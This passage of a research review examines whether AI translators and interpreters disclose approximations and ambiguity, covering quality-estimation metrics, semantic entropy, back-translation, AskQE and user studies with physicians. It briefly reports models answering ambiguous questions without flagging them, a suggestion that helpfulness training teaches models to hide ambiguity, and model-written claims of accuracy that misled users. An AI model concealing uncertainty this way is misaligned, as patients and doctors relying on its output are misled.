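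Gender is a more everyday case. An English-speaking witness may mention "a friend", and Spanish normally requires *amigo* or *amiga*. *ConGA* (2026) reports that when the English gave no clue to gender, both models tested defaulted to masculine forms with high confidence. In *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (2026), TowerPlus, a model with extra training in translation, was the best of those tested at using gender clues in a sentence. It also had the strongest masculine preference, between 89.1% and 92.8% depending on the language. The extra training had improved its use of clues but had not stopped it from defaulting to the masculine without them.

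Outside translation, Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models point out ambiguities they can identify. They gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has a different answer for each film version. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones, but they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When asked the questions themselves, they nearly always answered. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of ambiguous questions, and models asked even less often when given background documents.

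These were older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may behave differently. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) used conversations in which one person directs another to build a structure in the game Minecraft. They found that models asked more questions, and more relevant ones, when they reasoned before replying. The models also questioned vague references such as "the previous one" more often than the human builders, who mostly guessed and let their partner correct them. Guessing works well in Minecraft because the partner can see a misplaced block at once, whereas a speaker in an interpreted conversation usually can't see a wrong guess.

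AI systems may become less likely to flag approximations as a conversation gets longer. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), which concerns ordinary chat with an assistant, not machine translation, reports that most models become less likely to ask for needed clarification as a dialogue goes on. Models also differ in how often they guess at facts they do not know. In tests that the firm Artificial Analysis published in October and November 2026, leading models guessed on 4% to 59% of the questions they failed to answer correctly, but those tests did not measure translation.

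### What changes when a model has instructions

A model's default behaviour matters less if a hospital can simply instruct it to follow an interpreter's code. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving a leading model such a code and counting the disclosures. The nearest study is by Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*. They had models translate dialogue from film subtitles between Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked each translation against a list of requirements covering meaning, purpose and social fit. It was also one of the ten systems tested, so it graded some of its own work. On difficult scenes, fuller instructions helped seven models considerably:

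| What the model received | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| A plain instruction to translate | 36.4% |
| The same, plus the context of the conversation | 40.3% |
| A structured brief on purpose and tone | 49.0% |
| That brief, plus notes on the two languages and cultures | 51.3% |

So instructions can change how a model interprets, and a study that uses only a plain prompt will underrate the model. But Haznitrama and Oh scored whether the message got across, not whether the model flagged an approximation. Their method also couldn't improve Google Translate or the two other specialised systems in the study, because these accept only a text and a pair of languages.

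Fantinuoli offers a sample instruction for live interpreting. If confidence in the speech recognition falls below 0.75, or estimated translation quality falls below 0.6, the system should paraphrase cautiously and add a hedge such as "approximately", or leave out the doubtful words. He says the thresholds would need tuning, but the wording needs more work. If a patient says she took ten tablets and the doctor hears "approximately ten tablets", the doctor will think the patient was unsure. Leaving out the number would be worse. Under NCIHC's transparency standard, the system would have to make clear whose doubt it was, for example by saying "The interpreter did not hear the number clearly."

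*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), a study of how three commercial models translate the ancient physician Galen, warns that models may confidently render damaged passages as nonsense where a human translator would flag a problem. It suggests a better instruction: keep a Greek technical term of uncertain meaning in transliteration, with a best guess in brackets, as expert translators already do. The same approach would suit *ataque de nervios*.

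To build a live speech interpreter that flags approximations, a developer first needs a model that accepts instructions. *Seeking guidance on building a low-latency AI-powered simultaneous interpretation platform*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, describes GPT-Realtime-Translate as fast and accurate but unable to accept instructions or a glossary. The developer reports that OpenAI's general voice model could accept both, but it paused, was less fluent and behaved "more like a conversational assistant". Those are faults at a conference, but a model that can stop and ask a question may be the better choice in a clinic, where people take turns anyway.

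OpenAI's *Realtime prompting guide* shows that developers can tell voice models how to handle unclear audio. It also reports that replacing "inaudible" with "unintelligible" in the instruction improved how a model handled noise. Since changing one word can affect a model's behavior, a hospital can't assume that pasting a code of ethics into the instructions will work.

### Why the doubt does not reach the listener

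One cause is the training data. A translation model learns from pairs, each consisting of a source text *f* and a translation *e*. Training adjusts the model to minimise

$$-\sum_n \log P(e_n \mid f_n)$$

which means making each translation in the data as probable as possible. If nine in ten of the translations that mention "a friend" have *amigo*, the model learns to give *amigo* a probability of about 90%. Nothing in a pair indicates that the English left the matter open. Google's open translation model TranslateGemma had an even narrower diet. As the Google Translate Research Team explains in the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), another model wrote 128 candidate translations of each selected source text, and an automatic metric picked out the best for training. A split between *amigo* and *amiga* among the 128 would have been useful evidence of an ambiguity, but the selection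 discards it.

This cause has less effect on a general language model, because it has also learned from dictionaries, textbooks and annotated translations. GPT-4o could produce annotated translations when Bremerman and colleagues asked for them.

The next loss occurs when the system chooses its output. In the simplest case it picks

$$\hat{e} = \arg\max_e P(e \mid f)$$

the single most probable translation. Suppose that for "si me hace algo" a model gives 40% to "you", 35% to "he" and 25% to "she". It will write "you" every time, although "you" is more likely to be wrong than right, and the sentence will look just as it would at 99%. The formula also takes no account of what a mistake would cost. A general model chooses likely words too, but its output can include a note, and an instruction to add notes makes one more probable. Su and Cardie suspect a further obstacle in such models, which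 is that their training rewards answers that people rate as helpful and so teaches them to hide ambiguity. They did not test this explanation.

Scoring discourages notes directly. ChrF, a common metric, compares the sequences of characters in a translation with those in a reference translation. It combines precision *P*, the share of the output that matches the reference, with recall *R*, the share of the reference that the output covers. In its usual form,

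$$F = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

If a system's translation is "I had an *ataque de nervios* when my brother died" and the reference is identical, all ten words match and the score is 1, counting words instead of characters for simplicity. Adding the 14-word explanation from the first section, "That is an acute, intense episode after a major stress, often in the family", would make the translation more useful to a psychiatrist but lower its score to 0.78. Recall would still be 1, but precision would fall to 10/24.

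Briakou and colleagues found that human scorers also penalized wordier outputs, most often marking them as additions, omissions or non-translations. On automatic scores, Gemini 1.5 Pro was in the top group for two of eight languages. When the researchers excluded every source text for which any model had produced a wordier output, it was in the top group for six. Some of this change was due to refusals to translate rather than notes. The researchers discussed changing the scoring to reward useful comments, and said the instruction "output the translation and nothing else" worked quite well.

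Three of those four researchers later worked on TranslateGemma, whose standard prompt rules out "any additional explanations or commentary". Its training rewards included ChrF and a rating that penalised phrases no native speaker would use, which might well count against a borrowed term like *ataque de nervios*. Google's model card for *translategemma-27b-it* lists translated text as the only output, and the official input format has no field for instructions. A general language model is not subject to these pressures unless its developer tunes it on such scores, as Google did with Gemma 3 to make TranslateGemma, or gives it a similar prompt.

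Some uncertainty about what was said is lost before translation when a separate speech recogniser passes on only one transcript. If that transcript contains "liberty disease", a general language model may guess from context that it should be "liver disease". This is better than a literal translation, but the model doesn't flag the guess, and the doctor may want to know about it. A model that processes the audio directly doesn't depend on a separate transcript, but its developer still has to provide a way to report that a word was unclear.

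The last cause is commercial, and a better model would not remove it. Companies build live translators to keep up with the speaker, and most customers presumably prefer this. A tourist ordering dinner does not want to answer clarifying questions. OpenAI already sells both a translator that runs without interruption and a voice model that can stop to ask what somebody meant. A hospital that compares the two only on speed and fluency will probably buy the translator, even though it cannot ask for clarification.

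## Can software detect the passages that need a flag?

A voice model that can stop and ask a question also needs a way to tell when to ask. *Quality estimation* software predicts a translation's quality without a correct version to compare it with. It catches many plain mistakes but is less suited to approximations, because an approximation may be the best translation available. Since few utterances need a flag, even a fairly accurate detector can produce more false flags than correct ones.

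### Scoring a whole sentence

The simplest kind of quality estimation takes a source sentence *f* and its translation *e* and produces one number:

$$\hat{s} = g(f, e)$$

Developers collect translations that people have graded, then train the function *g* until its scores come close to the human grades. In one grading scheme, MQM, a person marks each error, and the translation usually loses 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. In another, ESA, a person marks the errors and then rates the translation from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect"). *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a scorer that a Google team built by replacing the text-writing part of the company's open model, Gemma 3, with a component that outputs a score.

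The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition for these programs. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports how often each program agreed with a human about which of two translations of the same passage was better, or that they were equally good. The rates are averages over 14 language pairs.

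| Program | What it sees | Agreement with the human |
|---|---|---|
| ChrF | Translation and a human reference translation | 55.4% |
| GEMBA-v2 | Source and translation | 53.3% |
| MetricX-25-QE | Source and translation | 52.4% |
| Sentinel-cand | Translation only | 49.4% |
| GPT-4.1, asked for a score | Source and translation | 48.9% |
| CometKiwi | Source and translation | 48.4% |
| Sentinel-src | Source only | 19.3% |

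Sentinel-src gives every translation of a passage the same score, so it was right only when the human had scored two translations equally, which happened about 19% of the time. Tossing a coin to choose the better translation would agree with the human on half of the remaining pairs, or about 40% of the total. Live interpreting never has a reference translation, and the best program that doesn't need one agreed with the human 53% of the time.

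Sentinel-cand did better than CometKiwi and GPT-4.1 without access to the source text. This suggests that much of what these programs detect is awkward wording, but the errors a doctor most needs to hear about are in wording that sounds fluent. Lavie and colleagues also report that specially written tests exposed a tendency to overrate fluent but irrelevant text, among other problems.

The organisers deliberately made the competition hard by choosing long, difficult passages and having people grade only those that the translation systems had rendered most differently. Short remarks in a clinic may be easier to score. General language models were also much better at telling which of two translation *systems* was better overall, and GPT-4.1 ranked first on that task. This could help a hospital choose a product, but not identify which sentences in a translation are doubtful.

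### Marking the words that are wrong

When a long sentence gets a low score, the listener still has to guess where the problem is. Error-span detection marks the faulty words and labels each error as minor or major. In an example from Lavie and colleagues, the Italian "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") is mistranslated as "I don't speak Spanish!", and a detector should mark "I" and "Spanish".

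One type of detector labels each piece of the translation as correct or faulty. GemSpanEval, the other program from Juraska and colleagues, is a language model that instead writes a list of errors with their severity and category. It also quotes some of the surrounding words so that readers can tell, for example, which "not" is the error in a sentence that contains two.

WMT compares the software's marks with a person's, character by character. Like ChrF, the score combines precision *P* (here the share of the software's marks that the person also made) with recall *R* (the share of the person's marks that the software found), but it weights them equally:

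$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If a person marks only "Spanish" and the software marks "speak Spanish", recall is 1, precision is 7/13, and the score is 0.70. The software gets half credit if it marks the right words but assigns the wrong severity. This scoring is stricter than flagging requires, since either mark would lead a listener to ask which language was meant. Lavie and colleagues found significant gaps between software and humans, and large differences between languages.

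*Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of language models as translation evaluators, notes that giving every passage equal weight can overstate the performance of a detector that misses many errors. Suppose nine sentences contain one error each and a tenth contains ten. A detector that finds the nine single errors but none of the ten has an average recall of 90%, even though it has found only 9 of the 19 errors. The study therefore also reports recall for severe errors alone, which would be more useful to a hospital.

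### Using the translation model's own probabilities

A developer with access to the probabilities that a translation model gives each piece of its output can use them as a measure of confidence at almost no extra cost. Park, Farooq and colleagues (2025), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Translation Tasks*, combine them into a score for the sentence, for example by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of its *L* pieces:

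$$G = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{L} p(t_i)\right)^{1/L}$$

They tested this on small, older models and found that average scores mostly fell between 0.7 and 0.9, which made them hard to interpret.

One translation by a California court's app shows why. The app turned "tendré miedo si me hace algo" into "But I'll be scared if you do something to me", which has ten words. If the model gave "you" a probability of 40% and every other word 98%, the geometric mean would be 90%, and the sentence would look safe despite the doubtful word. Park and colleagues' display colours each piece of the translation by its probability, so "you" would stand out.

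A word can also get a low probability because it has a synonym that fits equally well. A model may split its probability between "scared" and "afraid", for example, and neither needs a flag. A model can also give a high probability to a translation that does need one. It may have learned to translate "a friend" as the masculine *amigo*, even though the English doesn't specify the friend's gender.

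One entry in the 2025 competition, UvA-MT, graded translations, including those by other systems, by the average probability a model gave their words. It agreed with the human on 46.4% of pairs, less often than the program that never saw the source. It did better on gross failures in Serbian, many of which were in the wrong alphabet and so presumably got very low probabilities.

### Comparing several translations of the same sentence

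*Semantic entropy* separates differences in meaning from differences in wording. The software translates the same sentence many times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and groups together the translations that mean the same thing. It then measures how evenly they are spread across the groups:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of translations in group *i*. If every translation has the same meaning, *H* is 0. With the split supposed earlier for "si me hace algo" (40% "you", 35% "he", 25% "she"), *H* is 1.08 with natural logarithms. "Scared" and "afraid" fall into the same group and add nothing.

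Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, tried this on short Chinese sentences and phrases. Eleven versions of the open Qwen models each produced 50 English translations of each. A smaller program, trained on 200,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4.1, identified which translations meant the same.

All eleven models had higher average entropy on ambiguous sentences than on similar unambiguous ones, but the size of the difference depended heavily on how the model was trained. A *base* model has learned only to continue text, while an *instruction-tuned* model, like a commercial assistant, has also been trained to follow requests.

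| Model | Ambiguous | Unambiguous | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 1.61 | 1.31 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

Instruction tuning can hide an ambiguity by making a model produce the same meaning every time. The Chinese phrase *bǎohù zhǔrén de māo* can mean "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". The base version of Qwen3-8B produced the first meaning 36% of the time and the second 46%, with the rest unclear or poor. After instruction tuning, it always produced the first meaning, while the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B always produced the second. Each tuned model's translations would have an entropy of zero, so a user of either would see no sign of a problem, although comparing the two models would have revealed it. When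 Mo and colleagues pooled the translations from all eleven models, the difference between ambiguous and unambiguous sentences was 0.28, almost as large as for the best base model. However, five of the eleven were base models, so a pool of commercial assistants might do worse.

Mo and colleagues used translation to study uncertainty and did not build a detector, so they report no rate of missed or false flags. The averages suggest that both would be common. On a second set of sentences, which were longer and mostly came from the internet, the differences shrank to between 0.02 and 0.13. A detector would also need a separate threshold for each model, because the base version of Qwen2.5-7B had far higher entropy on clear sentences than the instruction-tuned version had on ambiguous ones.

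Entropy also depends on how common each reading is. Even base models almost always chose the first meaning when translating a Chinese phrase that can mean either "it is the weak who are protected" or "it is the weak who protect". An interpreter would usually choose that meaning too, and would usually be right. Entropy can also stay low because the translation preserves the ambiguity. An ambiguous Chinese pronoun can often become an equally ambiguous English one, and then nothing needs a flag.

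Mo and colleagues simply asked twelve instruction-tuned models whether sentences were ambiguous, and only two did better than a program that always answered "no" would have done. Reasoning step by step made most models' answers more balanced but led to other errors. Given a phrase that could mean "all the damaged machines" or "the completely damaged machines", a difference that would matter to an insurer, Qwen3-32B listed both readings, decided that the first was more natural, and declared the phrase unambiguous. The models in this study were fairly small and open, and the older commercial models that Su and Cardie tested were better at recognising ambiguous questions when asked directly.

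Fifty translations take more computing than one. A system could produce them at the same time, but it would still have to compare their meanings before deciding whether to interrupt. This method seems practical for a discharge letter but harder to use in conversation.

### Translating back and asking questions

Feinberg and colleagues used human translators for back-translation, but software can also do it, without access to the translation model's probabilities. Software can then measure how similar the result is to the source, or a doctor can read it. If "no contest" has been translated as "no hay competencia", an English-speaking clerk can see the mistake in the back-translation, "there is no competition".

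The second translation can introduce its own error and cause a false flag. It can also hide a loss of meaning. If a patient says *mama* in Marshallese, meaning her aunt, and the software translates it as "mother", the second translation returns *mama*, which matches the original perfectly.

*AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) adds a step that makes the comparison more specific. It is meant for English speakers who have to decide whether to use a translation they cannot read.

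1. GPT-4o lists the facts in the English source, and a second program discards any that contradict it.
2. A language model writes questions that the source answers, about three per sentence. For "Take two tablets every six hours", these might be "How many tablets?" and "How often?"
3. Google Translate puts the translation back into English.
4. The language model answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the back-translation.
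5. The software compares the two answers and averages the results over all *N* questions:

$$\text{AskQE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(A_i^{\text{source}}, A_i^{\text{back}})$$

*D* is a measure of similarity, such as the overlap between the words of the two answers. Suppose the original says "every six hours" and the translation says "every four hours". The answers to "How many tablets?" match and score 1. The answers to "How often?" share two of three words and score 0.67. The average is 0.83, a high score for a translation with a potentially dangerous error. A doctor who saw the two answers side by side would notice the error at once, so the answers are probably more useful than the score.

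Ki and colleagues tested the system on biomedical texts translated from English into German, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese, in which professional translators had annotated the errors. Its average score was 0.736 for translations with no real errors and only slightly lower, 0.688, for those with critical ones. Its best version had a rank correlation of 0.265 with human judgments, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The other methods they compared had even lower correlations.

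They also simulated a user who accepts translations with no more than minor errors and rejects the rest:

| Basis for the decision | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| AskQE, by word overlap | 75.75% |
| AskQE, rejecting only above five mismatched answers | 74.19% |
| Similarity of the back-translation | 68.85% |
| xCOMET score | 63.77% |
| MetricX score | 59.57% |

The rule in the second row must accept nearly every translation, because the system asks only 3.4 questions per passage on average and few translations can have more than five mismatched answers. It was still right 74% of the time, apparently because most translations were acceptable. AskQE's best result, in the first row, is barely better than that, and the other methods did worse.

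The system had trouble with changes of degree, such as "small" becoming "very small", and patients depend on words of degree to describe pain. It also had trouble with added details that the context already implied. Ki and colleagues tested only translation out of English, so their results cover what a doctor says to a patient but not the patient's answers.

### Speech and smaller languages

None of these methods can recover a word that speech recognition has lost. A faithful translation of "liberty disease" may get a good score, and the back-translation will match. The speech recogniser's probabilities would be a better guide, and Fantinuoli's sample instruction uses them.

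The WMT competition offers little evidence on this point. The 2025 test included speech from videos, with uncorrected automatic transcripts, but the quality estimation programs received only text. WMT (2026) planned to provide the surrounding material in that year's test, and its test format has fields for the video and the automatic transcript. But the videos are still recordings made for an audience, not conversations between a patient and a doctor.

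For low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, the most useful results concern very bad translations. Lavie and colleagues tested whether a second human and the software could find the translations that one human had scored below 10 out of 100. The figures are *F<sub>1</sub>* scores, which combine precision and recall as above.

| Translation from English into | Second human | Claude 4 | GPT-4.1 | Program that saw only the source |
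|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 77% | 84% | 76% |
| Serbian | 86% | 73% | 74% | 8% |
| Bhojpuri | 78% | 61% | 39% | 18% |
| Icelandic | 46% | 49% | 54% | 26% |
| Estonian | 24% | 19% | 23% | 14% |
| Russian | 13% | 16% | 15% | 13% |

The last column is needed to interpret the others. A program that flags every translation gets an *F<sub>1</sub>* of 2*p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the share of translations that are really bad. It would score 76% if about 61% of the Arabic translations were disastrous, so Claude 4's 77% is hardly better than flagging everything. But in Serbian, both models clearly detected something.

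Many of the failures in Arabic, Bhojpuri and Serbian were translations into the wrong language, dialect or alphabet, such as standard Arabic where Egyptian was required. People spotted these far more reliably than software did. A program that identifies the output language should easily catch some of them, and WMT suggests this as one approach for 2026. In Russian, the two humans agreed so seldom that their scores gave no stable standard for the software to match. The researchers chose each program's threshold after seeing the human scores, so the results would be worse in real use.

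According to Lavie and colleagues, scorers trained on human grades are also likely to be biased against translations into low-resource languages, giving them lower and less consistent scores. If a hospital used the same threshold for every language, a good Somali translation would probably get more false flags than an equally good Spanish one.

### Why approximations get through

Most of these methods test for errors, but an interpreter's duty to disclose also covers renderings that contain none. WMT's new task for 2026 is to determine whether a translation is free of errors, so that people can use it "without further human intervention". A translation qualifies if a human has scored it at least 85 and marked no errors. "My mother had breast cancer" could easily pass as a translation of a sentence containing *mama*, but an interpreter would still need to flag the ambiguity.

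Nobody seems to have run the methods on the examples from earlier sections, but the way they work suggests what each would catch.

| Passage and rendering | Learned score | Semantic entropy | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No contest" as "no competition" | Probably catches it | Catches it if some samples use the legal sense | Catches it |
| "Si me hace algo" as "if you do something to me" | May catch it | Catches it if samples vary the subject | Unreliable, because polite "you" takes the same Spanish verb |
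| *Mama* as "mother" | Probably misses it | Catches it only if some samples say "aunt" | Misses it |
| *Ataque de nervios* as "panic attack" | May mark a minor error | Catches it only if samples differ in meaning | Catches it, because *ataque de pánico* comes back |
| *Ataque de nervios* as "attack of nerves" | May mark awkward English | Catches it only if samples differ in meaning | Misses it, because the original comes back |

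The last row is a problem for anyone who relies on back-translation, because a more literal rendering is more likely to translate back into the original words, even if an English-speaking psychiatrist would learn almost nothing from it.

Tests of specialised vocabulary show a similar weakness. *TERMJUDGE* (2026) describes a program that compares each technical term with a glossary and uses a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to judge any rendering that differs. On biomedical texts translated from English into French, its rankings of translations by their use of terms matched human rankings 60.6% of the time, against 58.3% to 59.1% for general scorers. In transcripts of research talks, giving the translation systems a glossary cut the share of terms with a wrong equivalent from 18.6% to 9.3%, by the program's count. CometKiwi's scores hardly changed, and were higher for the translation made without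 the glossary in 11 of 16 comparisons.

In geoscience articles where humans had labelled every term, the program found 61% of the errors, and 63% of the errors it reported were real. It accepted 40 of 65 literal renderings that the translation system had invented, and in one of those cases its output stated that specialists used the term. "Attack of nerves" is the same kind of rendering, so a similar program could well accept it too. A hospital could improve on this for terms it already knows about, such as *ataque de nervios*, by listing them as having no English equivalent. A list cannot help with a term nobody has thought of, or with a word like *mama* that is ambiguous only in some conversations.

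The only experiment here that directly tested detection of untranslatable sentences is a small one by Bremerman and colleagues. They combined 100 basic Spanish sentences with 130 from their own dataset, ten for each of their thirteen types of mismatch, and asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to pick out the untranslatable ones. Labelling every sentence untranslatable would have scored 56.5%. The model classified 70.4% correctly with no examples and 76.1%, or 13 more sentences, with one example of each type.

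Unlike quality estimation, this approach examines the source before anyone has translated it, so a fluent translation cannot skew the result and there is still time to ask the speaker a question. But the test included puns and tongue-twisters, and it provided no context that might have settled an ambiguity. Bremerman and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so readers cannot tell whether the model mostly missed untranslatable sentences or mostly flagged ordinary ones. The difference matters because most sentences in real conversations are translatable.

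### Why most flags may be false

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 utterances in a clinic need a flag, and that a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. That would be a good result compared with the others in this section.

| | Needs a flag | Needs none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 flags are correct, or about one in four. In general, if a share *b* of utterances needs a flag, and the detector catches a share *r* of those and wrongly flags a share *w* of the others, the share of flags that are correct is

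$$\frac{rb}{rb + w(1-b)}$$

The figure of 20 is an assumption, since nobody has counted how many utterances need a flag, and the number depends on the conversation. In a psychiatric assessment or a family history, 100 in 1,000 might need one. The same detector would then give 80 correct flags and 45 false ones, so nearly two in three would be right. With 20 in 1,000, cutting false flags from 5% to 1% of ordinary utterances would raise the share of correct flags to about the same level, provided the detector still caught 80% of the utterances that need one. A stricter threshold usually misses more of those utterances, so choosing the threshold is part of deciding how to train a system.

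If Claude Opus 4.7 with examples was equally accurate on both kinds of sentence in the Spanish experiment, it would catch about 15 of the 20 utterances that need a flag and wrongly flag about 234 of the other 980. Roughly one flag in sixteen would be correct. A newer model given the whole conversation might do much better.

Accuracy is a misleading way to report such results. The detector in the table is right about 947 of the 1,000 utterances, or 94.7%. One that never flags anything is right about 980, or 98%, and is useless. For its 2026 task, WMT chose the Matthews correlation coefficient as the main measure because it expected a similar imbalance:

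$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

*TP* and *FP* are the correct and false flags, *FN* the missed disclosures, and *TN* the utterances that the detector correctly left unflagged. A perfect detector scores 1, and the one in the table scores 0.43. A detector that never flags anything scores 0 by convention, because the formula would divide by zero. Neither this score nor accuracy reflects how serious a mistake is. A false flag on "Take a seat" wastes a few seconds, while a missed flag on *mama* could put the wrong woman in a family tree.

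## Do flags help the people who rely on the translation?

Even if a detector flagged every doubtful passage, the flags wouldn't help doctors and court clerks who ignored or misunderstood them. Most experiments on this question have asked participants only to judge written translations, which is easier than judging them while holding a conversation. Feedback about the translations usually improved participants' decisions, but some kinds misled them, and hardly any studies have tested feedback on patients.

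### What people do without flags

In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 452 visitors to a Washington museum help a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost. The visitors read her messages in Spanish and English, and chose which of two pictures showed where she had been. In one message, she wrote in Spanish that she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the English read "Write letters and signs of many languages". This mistranslation pointed to a wall of sticky notes instead of a floor covered in writing.

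Visitors with little or no Spanish chose less accurately when a translation was misleading, but the errors did not significantly affect their confidence. Those with no Spanish also didn't notice when the English was odd, as in "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase". Xiao and colleagues conclude that people relied on the translations because they had no other way to decide, not because they were sure the translations were right. A flag that only lowers trust would still leave them with no other way to decide. However, the stakes were low, and only 63 of the visitors knew no Spanish.

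People may be less likely to ask what a speaker meant when a machine is involved in the conversation. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) describes a 2016 experiment by Corti and Gillespie, in which people talked with a software agent through a text screen or through a person who spoke its words aloud. Participants tried to clear up misunderstandings less often on the text screen, and less often still if they knew that software had produced the words. The effect may be weaker with an AI interpreter, because it passes on a human's words.

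Many misunderstandings seem to go unnoticed in translated conversations. For *Corpus of Cross-lingual Dialogues with Minutes and Detection of Misunderstandings* (2025), annotators marked 222 misunderstandings in 14 two-person meetings held through machine translation and attributed 36.5% of them to translation errors. The speakers acknowledged only 57% of the 222.

### Doctors deciding whether to hand over a translation

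*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) reports what seems to be the first experiment of this kind with doctors. Sixty-five physicians who knew no Chinese saw 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions, with Google's Chinese translations. For each sentence, they decided whether to give the translation to a patient who read only Chinese, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw the sentences again with help. Thirty got a label from quality estimation software, which graded how much of the meaning the translation kept, and the other 35 got a back-translation into English.

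Three bilingual physicians had already judged which translations were adequate and how much harm the others could do. Mehandru and colleagues scored each participant by

$$\text{CWA} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \pm\frac{c_s}{5}$$

where *S* is the number of sentences and *c<sub>s</sub>* the confidence in each decision, with a plus sign if the decision was right and a minus sign if it was wrong. Multiplied by 100, the score is 100 for someone who is always right and fully confident, and 20 for someone who is fully confident but right only 60% of the time.

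The labels raised the average score from 11.2 to 19.6. Back-translation hardly changed it (7.9 to 8.6). Practice probably doesn't explain the improvement, because both groups had seen the sentences before. But the physicians with back-translations were much better at stopping dangerous translations:

| English sentence, shortened | Risk from the translation | Right decision, with back-translation | Right decision, with label |
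|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and three drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee" | High | 91% | 37% |
| "Please try to drink fluids" | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The physicians seem to have followed the software's grades even when the grades were wrong. The software gave the life-threatening translation its lowest grade, and most physicians rejected that translation. It gave both high-risk translations the middle grade, meaning that they kept most of the meaning, and about half of the physicians or more would have handed them over. Of the nine translations with at least moderate risk, only two got the lowest grade, and two got the highest.

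Labels did help physicians accept good translations. This also matters because a patient whose doctor rejects a good translation may go home with nothing in writing. The experiment only let physicians accept or reject each translation. In practice, a doctor could have reworded jargon such as the epilepsy instruction's "clonazepam bridge" (a short course of the drug to cover a gap in treatment) and translated the instruction again.

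Physicians also rated their confidence in using the system at work lower with back-translation (1.6 out of 5) than with labels (2.6), though back-translation caught more of the harm. Almost a third of the translations in the test carried at least moderate risk, far more than physicians would normally see. In an earlier study of Google's Chinese translations of discharge instructions, which Mehandru and colleagues cite, 8% of sentences could have caused significant harm.

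Back-translation can also make people more confident in a translation without making it better. *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021) found this among people writing text for translation into a language they did not know. The two findings are compatible. A garbled back-translation is a good reason to stop, but a smooth one is much weaker evidence that the translation is right, because the second translation can restore what the first one lost, as with *mama*.

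### Four kinds of feedback compared

*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) compared four kinds of feedback in a study of 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish. Each person read 20 sentences of COVID-19 guidance with Spanish translations, and decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual reviewer first. They made each decision twice, once without feedback and once with it. Half of the translations were safe, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

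| Feedback | Right decisions with feedback | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong | Mental burden (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors in the Spanish | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% | 4.94 |
| Short explanation written by a language model | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% | 4.06 |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% | 4.06 |
| Table of questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 4.00 |

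The table showed AskQE's answers from the original beside its answers from the back-translation, with differing answers in blue and matching ones in orange. Every aid except the highlights led people to significantly better decisions than they had made alone. The table beat the explanations and the highlights, but its lead over plain back-translation could be due to chance.

The explanations misled people most often, although participants rated explanations, back-translations and the table equally helpful (4.39 out of 5). When a language model writes "the translation is accurate", the reader has nothing to check that claim against, while the table lets readers make the comparison themselves. One participant wrote, "if the statement is blue, I double check the phrase again."

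The highlights did badly because they marked words in Spanish. A reader who doesn't know what a word means learns little from being told it is wrong.

Participants recognised good translations more reliably than bad ones in every group except the one given explanations. Even with the best feedback, they were wrong almost a quarter of the time. A court clerk with people waiting would probably do worse, since these participants had no other work to do and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

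### Highlights and transcripts for translated speech

Highlights work better in a language the user can read. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) gave 45 people French recordings with English machine translations. They chose which sentences to send to a professional for retranslation. A program then answered a question from the finished text, and participants earned points if the answer was right. They lost points for each sentence they sent, and more for missing an error that made the program answer wrongly.

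| Help | Questions answered correctly | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 |
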